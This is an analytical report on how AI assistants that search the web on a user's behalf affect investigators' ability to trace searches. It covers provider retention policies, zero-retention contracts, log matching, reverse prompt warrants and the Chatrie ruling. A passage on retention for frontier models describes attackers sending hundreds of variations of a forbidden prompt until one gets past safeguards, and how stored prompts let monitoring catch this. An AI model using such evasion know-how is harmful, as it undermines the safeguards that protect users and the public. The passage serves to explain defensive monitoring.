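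The objection to forwarding her IP address is that she never visited the plant site. An agent may consult dozens of sites for one question, and each would receive her address without her knowing which sites they were. Petersson and Nilsson acknowledged that their header exposes information some users consider sensitive. OpenAI protects users' privacy by not giving their IP addresses to search companies, and forwarding would remove that protection for everyone to help with a small number of investigations. It would also help police more in some cases than in others, because many addresses are shared by a household or by hundreds of mobile customers.

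A second approach is a *delegated credential*, a digital document in which a user authorises a particular agent to act for them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding such credentials to OAuth, the login method that connectors already use. The site could then check who had authorised the agent and what it was allowed to do, which would make responsibility easier to trace.

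This makes sense where a site already needs to know its users, as a bank or a store of patients' genetic data does. A credential could also have solved part of Amazon's problem by identifying both the customer and the agent. For ordinary reading it would be a large step backwards, because people can now open most web pages without proving who they are. Meunier and Major's warning about tracking through personal keys also applies here. And a credential shows only that the woman authorised the agent in general, not that she asked for a particular search.

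The third approach gives the site a code that the site can't link to a user on its own. Chan and colleagues argued in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) for giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, partly because investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident. A provider could attach a similar code to every request and keep the list that connects codes to accounts. The site would log the code, and police would need a court order to make the provider look it up. Car number plates work similarly, since other drivers can write one down but usually can't find out the owner's name.

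The hard part of the design is deciding how often the code changes. If a person keeps one code everywhere, it becomes a cookie that they can't delete, and Arnold's case suggests that the searches linked to it could reveal who they are. A different code for each site would still let a site group a person's visits, but two sites couldn't compare records by code. A new code for every request would give the site no way to link searches. It would help police trace a single log entry to a person, but it wouldn't help researchers who look for signs of illness in months of searches.

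EFF's complaint about keyword warrants would also apply to any of these codes. Police could collect every code a site had logged for one page and ask the provider to name all the users, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. They might get better results than from Google, because each code would lead to an account and not just to an address. The objection from the ACLU and the library groups would also remain, since requiring a court order to identify users may not reassure someone looking up an abortion clinic or a political group.

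Of the three, a code that changes with each request seems the best fit for open web pages, because it reveals the least to the site and still gives a court something precise to ask about. It needs a cooperative provider, and a scraping firm that disguises its searches wouldn't pass the code on. An answer from a saved copy also produces no request to attach the code to. The provider has to keep its list as well, because police can't trace a code in the site's log to a person if the provider has already deleted the entry.

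## What the assistant's provider records and how long it keeps it

A provider doesn't need to attach codes to its requests to know who its users are, because it has their conversations, and usually their accounts, on its own servers. The obvious reply to worries about the lost search footprint is therefore that it has only moved. Police who once went to Google can go to OpenAI, and OpenAI can watch for dangerous searches itself. That reply depends on five premises:

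1. The provider records the search.
2. The record leads to a particular person.
3. The record still exists when somebody wants it.
4. An investigator can match a request in a search engine's or website's log to the provider's record of it.
5. The provider notices a dangerous search without waiting for anyone to ask about it.

A detective who starts from a website's log needs all of these except the last, but if the detective already has a suspect, they can ask for that person's account without having to match a log entry to it. For early warning, the provider has to notice the search and know which user it was for, but it doesn't need to keep the record for long.

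Providers publish enough about their records to test the first three. These mostly hold for someone who signs in, pays for a subscription and keeps old chats, but they can fail completely for someone who uses the same model through another company's website.

### What a provider can hold

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects from ChatGPT users. Account information includes a name, contact details, a date of birth and any payment details. Content includes prompts, uploaded files and data from services the user connects. The user's browser or device also sends an IP address, the time of each request and details of the device.

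Google can hold much of this about a signed-in user. It is less likely to have the conversation, which includes clues about motive that the assistant drops when it turns a request into a search query. If the woman tells ChatGPT that her dog weighs 12 kilos and asks how soon he would show symptoms, OpenAI has all of that in her own words.

A provider can also link questions that a search engine can't. The invented patient who asked about itching, weight loss and dark urine over two months left the search engine with three unconnected queries. All three could be in one ChatGPT history, so OpenAI may be better placed than Bing to repeat the pancreatic cancer study. This works only if the person uses only one assistant, because using ChatGPT at home and Copilot at work would split the history between two companies.

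A payment card links an account to a person more strongly than a cookie does, since the bank has usually checked who the cardholder is. But the payer may be a parent or a flatmate, and people can open a free account under an invented name. OpenAI uses outside firms to check some users' age or identity, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* notes that since July 2026 the company may ask consumers to confirm theirs. Neither company's policy suggests that most users have proved who they are.

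### Does the record include the search itself?

A saved conversation may not include every detail of the assistant's searches. To match a conversation to an entry in a website's log, an investigator would want the queries the assistant sent, the addresses of the pages it opened and the time of each. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't mention these details specifically, although its broad categories could cover them.

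The clearest documentation is about connectors, which OpenAI now calls apps. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes the log entries that an organisation with ChatGPT Enterprise can download when its staff use one. If the woman worked at a veterinary college and used the poisons service's connector there, part of the entry might look like this, with invented values:

```
timestamp: 2026-05-14T21:14:11.382Z
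user_id: user-7QmX02dLr5
user_email: jo@vetcollege.example
app_name: toxins
app_type: MCP
conversation_id: c-41be90d2
log_type: request
input: plant=oleander, animal=dog
```

A second entry records what the service sent back. In OpenAI's example, it includes the title and web address of each document. Together, the two entries connect an exact query to one employee's email address and a timestamp more precise than those in most website logs.

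But these logs are for organisations, and this layout covers calls to connectors, not ordinary web searches. OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously, so any lasting copy belongs to the employer.

OpenAI's documentation on web search mainly covers what other companies receive. OpenAI describes the queries that Enterprise and Edu workspaces send to Bing as "disassociated" from the user's account, but this refers to Bing's copy. If OpenAI keeps its own copy, it could still be attached to the account.

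OpenAI probably stores at least part of this. Saved chats keep the links in ChatGPT's answers, which are a partial list of the pages it relied on. Rudzki could name ChatGPT's search suppliers because its servers sent details of each result to the user's browser, so OpenAI's systems must have matched results to conversations at that moment. The company would also want such records for fixing faults and checking suppliers' bills. None of this establishes how long OpenAI keeps the queries, or whether it keeps the addresses of pages that ChatGPT opened but did not cite.

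The gap hardly matters to a detective who has a suspect, because the conversation is better evidence than the queries, but it matters much more to one who has only a log entry. The researcher in OpenAI's cancer-drug example never typed "CHS-114", so searching users' prompts for that name wouldn't find the researcher. The name might appear in ChatGPT's answer, but only if ChatGPT's own search turned up something worth including.

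Anthropic's consumer rules leave a similar gap. Its policy now describes what it receives when Claude completes tasks for a user. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the policy also lists "agentic sessions" as a way to exchange inputs and outputs with Claude. A web search during such a session would presumably be covered too.

An assistant provider's business records can last far longer than a search engine's. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes transcripts of sessions with two of its agents, Claude Code and Cowork, on employees' own machines. By default, Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years if employers can retrieve them through its compliance system. A transcript of an agent's work would normally include its searches. If these do, an employer could look up an agent's searches years after Google had anonymised its own record of them.

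Microsoft's 2025 guidance for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes tools that let an employer's administrators see the exact web queries Copilot derived from an employee's prompts. The employer can therefore identify the employee behind a search, which Bing can't do.

### How long the record lasts

A company's *retention period* is how long it keeps a record before deleting it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out nearly the same rules for consumers. For businesses and developers, the main documents are OpenAI's guide to API data and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* All of these rules allow a company to keep records longer when the law requires it.

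| Type of record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans |
| Business accounts | Until someone deletes the chat or the employer's time limit expires | Until someone deletes the chat or the employer's time limit expires |
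| API use | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; some features store data until the developer deletes it | Up to 30 days; some features store data for longer |
| Zero-retention contracts | No prompts or answers once the request is complete | No prompts or answers once the request is complete, but normally unavailable for the newest models |
| Content flagged for safety | Possibly longer than usual, with no stated maximum | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the scores that flagged it |

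Ordinary chats have no expiry date. If the woman never deletes the oleander conversation, OpenAI could still have it in ten years, which is far longer than Google keeps full IP addresses in its advertising data.

But users control this record, and a guilty user has a reason to delete it. In the Kurtz case, police applied for their warrant eight weeks after the last day it covered. If Kurtz had asked ChatGPT about the house, OpenAI would still have had the chat if he had left it in his account, but would normally have erased it several weeks before police applied if he had deleted it on the night of the attack. If he had searched through a developer's agent and OpenAI's 30-day log was the only copy, that record would normally have been erased before police applied too, even if nobody had deleted it.

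OpenAI (2026) commits to preserving a user's data for 90 days when a US government agency makes a valid legal request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. This helps only if police realise within the first few weeks that they should ask OpenAI.

The employer's time limit can also be short, because OpenAI lets the owner of an Enterprise workspace set a limit of as little as 90 days. But according to ConductAtlas' *Data Deletion Timeline*, OpenAI changed its business terms in May 2026 so that it may keep deleted or unsaved business chats beyond 30 days if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

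Anthropic keeps flagged content longest, which should help investigators, since the chats they want may be among those its safety software flagged. It can keep the software's scores for up to five years after the text is gone. An investigator who arrived in the fourth year might learn that the software had flagged a chat as breaking the rules, but not what the chat contained.

If users allow Anthropic to train models on their chats, it may keep *de-identified* copies, without the details that link them to a person, for up to five years. OpenAI may also keep chats that it has separated from the user's account. These copies are of little use to a detective who starts with an account, although text can still identify someone after their name is removed, as Thelma Arnold's searches did.

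Anthropic's two documents on API use don't quite agree. According to one, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to the other, it keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models. The statements are compatible if 30 days is only an upper limit. But an investigator who asked on day 20 might get the whole conversation or nothing, depending on which reading is correct.

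In 2025, Google and Microsoft limited how long they kept consumer chats. Google deleted activity in its Gemini assistant after 18 months by default, and users could choose 3 or 36 months instead. If a user turned saving off, Google still kept chats for up to 72 hours. Microsoft kept consumer Copilot conversations for 18 months. Either company may have changed these periods since then.

### Contracts to keep nothing

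A business that handles medical records or trade secrets may not want an AI company to store its prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved API customers *zero data retention*, which means the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request.

Suppose the veterinary practice has such a contract and its agent opens the plant site's page for a pet owner. The provider keeps no copy of the question, but the plant site still logs the request. Anthropic warns its customers that website publishers may keep the addresses Claude fetches, under their own policies. If the owner had visited the page without an agent, their browser would usually have a record too. With the agent, the plant site's log may be the only record, and it doesn't identify the owner.

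The contracts cover the content of a request, but not all the other data it generates. OpenAI's guide defines "system data", which includes account information and usage statistics. OpenAI might therefore still be able to tell that the practice's account was active at 21:14, though not what anyone had asked.

Customers can also lose zero retention without meaning to. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool run small programs to filter the results, and Anthropic can keep data from those programs for up to 30 days. Zero retention therefore doesn't cover these versions unless the developer turns the filtering off. Similarly, in 2025, Google's cloud customers could arrange for it to store almost nothing, but if they connected a model to Google Search, Google kept the prompts and answers for 30 days.

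Since June 2026 Anthropic has also restricted zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2, and requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days wherever customers use them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and software can't detect that pattern if the prompts aren't stored.

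This makes a record more likely to exist for 30 days, but Anthropic may not hold it. When a customer uses one of these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stays in that cloud. Anthropic is also letting some eligible businesses keep zero retention for a limited time, and is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can put the monitoring data in storage the customer controls.

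OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar approach called Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks look for patterns across a customer's requests. The text stays in the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but can't read the prompts behind it.

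Both designs protect confidential material from the provider's staff while allowing some monitoring, but they also move the evidence an investigator would need from the provider to the customer. A hospital would probably cooperate if police asked about one of its employees, but a company under investigation itself would control the evidence against it.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

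A court can override any of these retention periods. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

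According to OpenAI, the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It exempted Enterprise and Edu customers, along with API customers who had such an agreement. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI then resumed its usual deletion but kept some data from April to September of that year for the lawsuit.

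Malkin (2026) reports in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* that a judge separately ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI had to de-identify them first.

News coverage sometimes confuses an order to keep chats with an order to hand them over. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* says a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to hand over more than 20 million chats that users had deleted. The May order only required OpenAI to keep chats, and the 20 million conversations all predated it.

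While the preservation order lasted, the provider kept most users' chats even after they deleted them. Regardless of what the user had searched for, a chat deleted in June 2025 probably still existed that September, whereas one deleted that November would normally have been gone by the new year. Neither an investigator nor a user can therefore work out from today's published rules alone whether an old record exists.

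### When the record stops short of a person

When people use ChatGPT without logging in, OpenAI has the conversation, an IP address and perhaps a cookie, much like what a search engine has for a signed-out user. OpenAI now holds the search footprint, which has the same weaknesses as before. OpenAI's retention article gives periods for saved and temporary chats but none specifically for people without an account.

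Police need more steps to identify someone who uses a developer's agent, because OpenAI may know only the developer's account. To find a pet owner who used the veterinary practice's agent, police might have to go from OpenAI to the practice for an IP address, and then to the broadband company. If the practice clears its logs every week, police have at most a week to reach it, however long OpenAI and the broadband company keep their records.

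Some developers send the provider more than this. Anthropic lets developers create profiles of their customers. It stores each profile until the developer deletes it, and the profile contains only what the developer chose to send.

When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Amazon, not Anthropic, processes the data and sets the retention rules. So an investigator who knows that a website's assistant runs on Claude may not know which company to ask for the data.

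Other assistants are designed to avoid keeping readable records. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, runs one of them, and its director of engineering for AI told TechRadar that a company "can't hand over what you can't read". ExpressVPN, which also has a privacy-focused assistant, recommends encryption all the way to the user's browser and a *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer that processes data without letting the computer's operator see it.

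Both companies are selling these products, and TechRadar didn't report an independent check of either. If the systems work as described, a court order would produce little or no conversation text, though the company might still have an email address, payment records and login times. A web search is harder to hide, because a search engine has to read a query to answer it. The search company could have the text of the query even if nobody had a readable record of who sent it.

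Finally, the assistant may have no provider. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. If the woman ran one on her laptop, no AI company would receive her question or have an account linked to it, and no external safety software would monitor it.

But the model could not search the web by itself. If she paid a search service, that company could have her queries along with her account and payment details. If the agent searched through her own connection, it could leave the larger footprint that any agent running on a user's device can leave. If the software saved the question she asked the model, it would be on the laptop, where an investigator would once have looked for her browser history.

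## Tracing a request back to a user through the provider

Police may be unable to find a search even if the provider has a full record of it under the user's real name. Suppose somebody has poisoned a neighbour's dog with oleander, and a detective obtains the plant site's log. One entry shows that ChatGPT-User opened the oleander page at 21:14:12 on May 14. The detective can tell that the request came from OpenAI, but only OpenAI could work out which user's question prompted it.

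*Log matching* means finding the entry in the provider's records that corresponds to a request in a destination's records. The claim that a provider's logs replace the lost footprint has a fourth premise, which is that investigators can match the logs. Whether they can depends partly on arithmetic and partly on the law.

### How many other requests would fit

The detective gives OpenAI a time and a page, and OpenAI looks for a matching request. It searches a window of time, say 60 seconds either side of the logged time, because the two companies' clocks may differ slightly and OpenAI may have recorded when the user sent the question instead of when its server opened the page. The server could open the page a minute after the question was sent if the model reasoned first.

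Other users' questions may have led ChatGPT to the same page within that window. On average, the number of these other requests is:

expected other matches = rate of requests × width of the window

The rate covers only this provider's requests for this page. If ChatGPT fetches the oleander page three times a day, the rate is 3 ÷ 86,400 per second. Over a 120-second window, that gives about 0.004 requests, so another user's request would turn up in roughly one case in 240. If ChatGPT fetches a page of live football scores 20 times a second, the same window would contain 2,400 other users' requests on average.

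| How often the provider fetches the page | Other matches within 60 seconds either way | Other matches within 1 second either way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a day | 0.004 | 0.00007 |
| Once a minute | 2 | 0.03 |
| 20 times a second | 2,400 | 40 |

Better clocks help a lot with the middle row, but they don't rescue the last one.

The formula uses an average rate, but real rates jump. After the local news reported the poisoning, many neighbors might ask ChatGPT about oleander. Searches from before the crime, which usually interest police most, are less affected.

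A worse problem arises when the right record no longer exists. If the poisoner deleted the chat and OpenAI has since erased it, a search of OpenAI's records for the oleander page would almost always find nothing. But if ChatGPT fetches a page once a minute on average, at random times, the chance that at least one other user's request falls in the window is about 86 percent. OpenAI could then match the request to an innocent person and name them, and no one could detect the mistake from the site's log.

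An assistant often opens several pages to answer a question. Police who know which pages it opened may be able to narrow down who made the request, because few users will have sent it to the same three pages in the same minute. This requires OpenAI to keep a list of the pages ChatGPT opened, and its published documents don't establish that it does.

### One code instead of 2,400 candidates

A *request identifier* would make the rate irrelevant. The provider would attach a new code to every request and store the code with the user's account. With invented values, the two records might be:

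```
Plant site: 14/May/2026 21:14:12 - /plants/oleander - ChatGPT-User - request 9f3c71ae
Provider:   request 9f3c71ae - account 5512087 - conversation 41be
```

Only one request would have this code, even if thousands of others fell in the window. The site would need to log the code, and common log layouts don't include it unless the owner adds a field. An agent signature can't replace the code, because requests for all of an operator's users can carry the same key.

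Connectors already offer something close to this. ChatGPT sends the poisons service one code for the user and another for the conversation, so a detective with that service's log could give OpenAI the codes instead of a time. OpenAI could presumably use the codes to look up the account, since it generated them.

### What saved copies do to the match

In RESONEO's test, ChatGPT reused a page for about half an hour before fetching it again. If it does this across all of OpenAI's servers, it would fetch an ordinary page only about twice an hour, however popular the page was. A second request would then rarely fall in the window, and the 2,400 figure would apply mainly to content that changes too quickly to reuse, such as live scores.

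That makes the log entry easier to match but much less informative. If 20 users a second wanted the page, about 36,000 people would read each saved copy, and police could use the log to trace only the one who triggered the fetch. The others caused no request, so a request identifier wouldn't help find them. OpenAI would have to search its own records for everyone who received that copy.

If ChatGPT answered from OpenAI's own index, the user's question left no entry in the site's log to match to an account. If the query reached Google through a scraping firm and a stranger's home internet connection, police might not realise they should ask OpenAI. They would have to work back from the household to the proxy seller, the scraping firm and then its customer, and they could get no further than the first of these that had kept no records.

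### Phone networks and VPNs

Police had a similar problem long before AI assistants. When hundreds of mobile customers share an IP address, the address and time in a website's log could match any of them. But every connection also has a *source port*, a number that the operator's equipment uses to send replies to the right phone. If the website logs the port and the operator keeps records of port use, police can usually identify one customer by matching the two sets of records.

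RFC 6302, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2011, advises websites to log the source port and an accurate time. Many don't log the port, and the Apache layout shown earlier has no field for it. In 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, complained that shared addresses were preventing investigators from identifying suspects, and called for operators to stop relying on them.

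The source port serves much the same purpose as a request identifier and is already part of every connection. It would identify a ChatGPT user only if OpenAI recorded which port its server had used for which user. Unlike a mobile operator, which generally can't see which page a customer opened, OpenAI knows what its own software fetched, so it can search by page even without an identifier.

A VPN company that keeps no connection logs can't match a connection to a user. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Proton VPN received 47 legally binding orders in the first half of 2026, all approved through the Swiss legal system. Each order required Proton to identify who had been connected to a particular server at a particular time, which is nearly what a detective would ask OpenAI. Proton had no data to hand over in any of these cases, or in any of the 458 since 2017. An outside audit in May 2026 confirmed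 that the service follows its no-logs policy.

These orders suggest what police could expect when a developer's agent runs under a zero-retention contract. The provider might be able to confirm that the developer's account was active, but it would have no prompt to match.

### The Maine warrant

Police have asked OpenAI to identify an unknown user at least once. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the case in Forbes after a court in Maine unsealed the warrant.

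According to heise's *Precedent*, the US federal agency Homeland Security Investigations had been looking since 2019 for the person who ran or moderated at least 15 child abuse forums, which had at least 300,000 users. The forums operated on Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses by relaying their traffic, so investigators could not identify the person in the usual way, through an internet provider.

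An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some examples. One was a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Another was a humorous poem ChatGPT had written, in the style of Donald Trump, about loving the song Y.M.C.A. The agency could use this text to identify an account, even though neither example was related to the crimes.

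The warrant asked OpenAI for information about whoever had entered those prompts, including their other conversations, the names and addresses on the account, and any payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, but its contents aren't public. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* says the agency sought no identifying information because it believed it already knew who the suspect was. That is hard to reconcile with Brewster's description of the warrant, which Pfefferkorn quotes directly in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*.

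By all accounts, the agency didn't need OpenAI's answer to identify the administrator. He had told the undercover agent that he had spent seven years in Germany, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he had tried to join the military. Those details led investigators to a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base in Germany, and military recruiters confirmed some of what he had said.

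The case shows that a court will issue such a warrant and that OpenAI will respond to one. It is weaker evidence that log matching works, because the agency had much better clues than a website's log provides. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so a long answer is likely to be unique, while many users can open the same page. It is also unclear whether the spreadsheet identified the right account, or any account.

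### Whether a page and a time are enough

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, called this kind of order a *reverse prompt warrant*. It requires the provider to identify who entered a given prompt, whereas an ordinary warrant seeks the chats of a named suspect. She thought the Maine warrant was properly narrow because it sought one account that had received particular long answers. She worried more that later warrants might cover everyone who had asked about some subject.

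OpenAI's policy on government requests could block those requests. Police have to specify a time period and give enough detail to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". An email address would meet the second requirement. The agency in Maine evidently met it with quoted text, although the current version of the policy took effect a few months later, in January 2026.

Whether the oleander log entry would satisfy the policy may depend on how often ChatGPT fetches the page. If it fetches the page three times a day, the page and a time accurate to the minute point to one account in practice, but for a busy page they don't. A strict reader of the policy could still reject both requests, because neither names an account and the police can't know how busy the page was until OpenAI tells them.

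Pfefferkorn asked how OpenAI would apply the rule to a prompt that several users had entered. She also asked whether it can search all of its users' chats for a phrase, how far back, and whether the answer differs between free and paid plans. In a March 2026 lecture, which she adapted as *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, she reasoned that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt and its answer, it could probably list every account that had entered a given prompt. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI can also search by the pages ChatGPT opened, which a detective with a website's log would need it to do.

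Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from OpenAI's Irish company, which generally requires police from other countries to go through diplomatic or similar channels. A detective who has only a log entry can't tell which company's rules apply, because the entry doesn't show where the user lives.

Preserving the data is also harder, because police who ask OpenAI to delay deletion would normally have to specify the user. Anthropic's report on government requests describes preservation as covering data "associated with an account". The data could be deleted while police are still trying to find the account.

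US law also leaves it unclear whether police would need a warrant to identify the user. The Stored Communications Act, which limits what technology companies may disclose, generally requires a warrant for the contents of communications but only a subpoena for basic account details. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers count as contents, and OpenAI treats them that way. A detective who asks only for the name on the account behind one page request might argue that a subpoena is enough, since a name isn't content. The obvious reply is that OpenAI would have to examine content to find the name.

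### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

The most important recent ruling on reverse warrants concerns phone locations. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but witnesses and video suggested the robber had been talking on a phone. The police obtained a *geofence warrant* requiring Google to find the phones within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery.

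The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how the police narrowed the results. Google first gave them data on 19 users, without the users' names. The police chose nine and got two hours of movements for each, then chose three and got their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6-3 that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they acquired Chatrie's location data. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, which three Pennsylvania justices accepted in Kurtz. Justice Kagan rejected that argument for this kind of data. She wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared a location history to a personal journal, or to emails and documents, which remain the user's own even when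 Google stores them.

The opinion doesn't mention AI, and its holding covers only location. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that its reasoning also applies to chats, which resemble a journal even more closely. They find firmer support in a 2010 appeals court decision that required a warrant for the contents of stored emails. Dissenting from the location ruling, Justice Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Google search history. He thought the third-party doctrine still squarely covered search history, but worried that the majority's logic would eventually extend to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether the ruling applies to keyword searches.

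Even if prompts get the same protection as location data, police can still obtain them with a valid warrant. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether a reverse warrant can be valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether police may search for people by what they typed.

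Courts had already split on whether warrants like this are too broad. In 2024 a different federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant, because Google had to search 592 million accounts to find a few. The Colorado Supreme Court, in the arson case, thought the search terms in a keyword warrant narrowed it enough. A reverse prompt warrant raises the same dispute, since OpenAI might have to search hundreds of millions of people's chats to find one sentence.

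Matching a single log entry looks less intrusive, because OpenAI could search a list of page requests from a two-minute window without opening anybody's conversation. None of these rulings covers such an order. If several accounts matched, OpenAI might copy Google's method and give police numbered candidates to choose from. Justice Jackson would have held the later stages of this method unconstitutional, because the police decided whose data to see next without going back to a judge. In Chatrie's case, the police first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

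A provider can also make itself unable to comply. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Since July 2025 it has stored location histories on users' devices, so it can no longer answer such warrants for that data. Pfefferkorn asked what changes would put OpenAI in the same position. Such changes would end log matching. Privacy groups such as EFF, which wants AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, would welcome them.

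### How often police ask

Government requests to OpenAI have risen about elevenfold in a year and a half. The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the earlier ones from its half-yearly reports for late 2024 and late 2025. *Non-content* requests are for details such as names and payment information, and *content* requests are for prompts, answers and files.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
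|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic received fewer requests, with 20 for non-content data and two for content in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received in that period, so police who obtain a warrant usually get some data.

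The counts don't separate reverse prompt warrants from ordinary ones, or show how many requests began with a website's log. The other known cases started with a suspect. In June 2026, for example, a Manhattan judge refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man already charged with securities fraud. The FBI had also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant. In cases like these, police can give the provider a name or an account, so they don't need to match a request to a user.

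### The Kurtz case with an assistant

Suppose John Kurtz had asked ChatGPT about his victim's address a few hours before the attack, under today's rules. As in the real case, police would have no suspect, and eight weeks later they would guess that the attacker had looked up the house and serve Google with a keyword warrant.

If ChatGPT had sent its query directly to Google, Google's response to the warrant would include an entry with an OpenAI IP address, the time and the street address searched. Police would then need a second warrant, for OpenAI. Matching the entry to an account should be easy, because hardly anyone asks ChatGPT about a particular house on a remote cul-de-sac, and first responders' searches came after the attack. If OpenAI had kept the query and complied with the warrant, it could probably identify a single account.

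The timing is much less favourable. Google took more than a year to answer the real warrant, and by then OpenAI would probably have the conversation only if Kurtz had left it in his account. Investigators now have to get the records before either company's retention period ends, and they can't send the second order until the first has produced a result.

If ChatGPT had used its own index or a scraping firm, Google's response wouldn't lead police to OpenAI. Police could avoid these problems by sending OpenAI a reverse prompt warrant for anyone who had asked about the house that week. This would work even if no request had reached Google, and they could send it at the same time as the one to Google. But they wouldn't know which assistant the attacker had used, if any, so they might have to send similar warrants to Anthropic, Microsoft and several others. A judge would have to accept another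 guess for each warrant, and each company would have to search its users' private conversations. OpenAI might also object that the warrant didn't identify an account.

If one of these routes succeeded, police could get better evidence than the IP address and two searches Google gave them. OpenAI might provide a name, a payment card and a conversation in which Kurtz explained what he wanted to know. Police would still have to establish that he was the one typing, so they would still need the surveillance and the DNA test.

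### The suspect's phone

Once police have a suspect, they may not need the provider, because a phone signed in to ChatGPT can show the user's saved chats.

A Washington Post review found ChatGPT records in 12 public court cases over two years, according to *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Police often find the chats on the suspect's own phone, because many people agree to a search. One student damaged several cars, then asked ChatGPT whether anyone could find out who had done it.

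Police can also use the phone to identify which account to name in a warrant, which satisfies OpenAI's rule and lets them ask for anything missing from the device. But they have to know whose phone to examine. In the Kurtz case, nobody had suspected him until Google's log led police to his house.

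## Whether providers spot dangerous searches themselves

The last of the five premises is that an AI provider notices dangerous searches without waiting for police to ask. Google told police about John Kurtz's searches more than a year after the attack. For Google to prevent the attack, someone there would have had to notice within hours that a person was looking up a house on a remote cul-de-sac, and find that alarming.

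### What search engines did with alarming queries

If search engines never spotted dangerous searches themselves, delegated search hasn't removed an early warning. The known cases suggest that the search footprint mainly helped investigate crimes afterwards. In *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*, Levenson recalls the trial of Brian Walshe. A jury convicted him in 2025 of murdering his wife, after prosecutors showed it Google searches such as "10 ways to dispose of a dead body". The searches in the Kurtz and Denver cases also came to light because police asked for them.

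Search engines answer some queries with crisis lines or warnings, but only the searcher sees these. It is unclear whether Google or Microsoft has ever screened ordinary queries for signs of violence and told police who sent them. A company that did so might prefer not to announce it.

The closest public testimony is about YouTube, which Google owns. In November 2026 its head of UK public policy gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024. According to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*, he said that YouTube removes too much hate speech to report every instance to the police, and that nobody has asked it to. YouTube has already judged that these posts break its rules, and search queries are far more ambiguous, so it would be surprising if Google reported them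 more readily.

People who knew the Southport killer were worried by his behaviour and referred him three times to Prevent, the UK's anti-terrorism programme. He had also viewed violent material on his school's computers. Roe (2026), in *The Southport Inquiry recommends extending powers under the Online Safety Act*, notes that the inquiry recommended adequate guidance for schools on monitoring. A school at least knows which pupil it is monitoring and can talk to him.

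Review by AI providers may therefore be a new source of early warning rather than a replacement for one that was lost. It could still be valuable, depending on what it catches.

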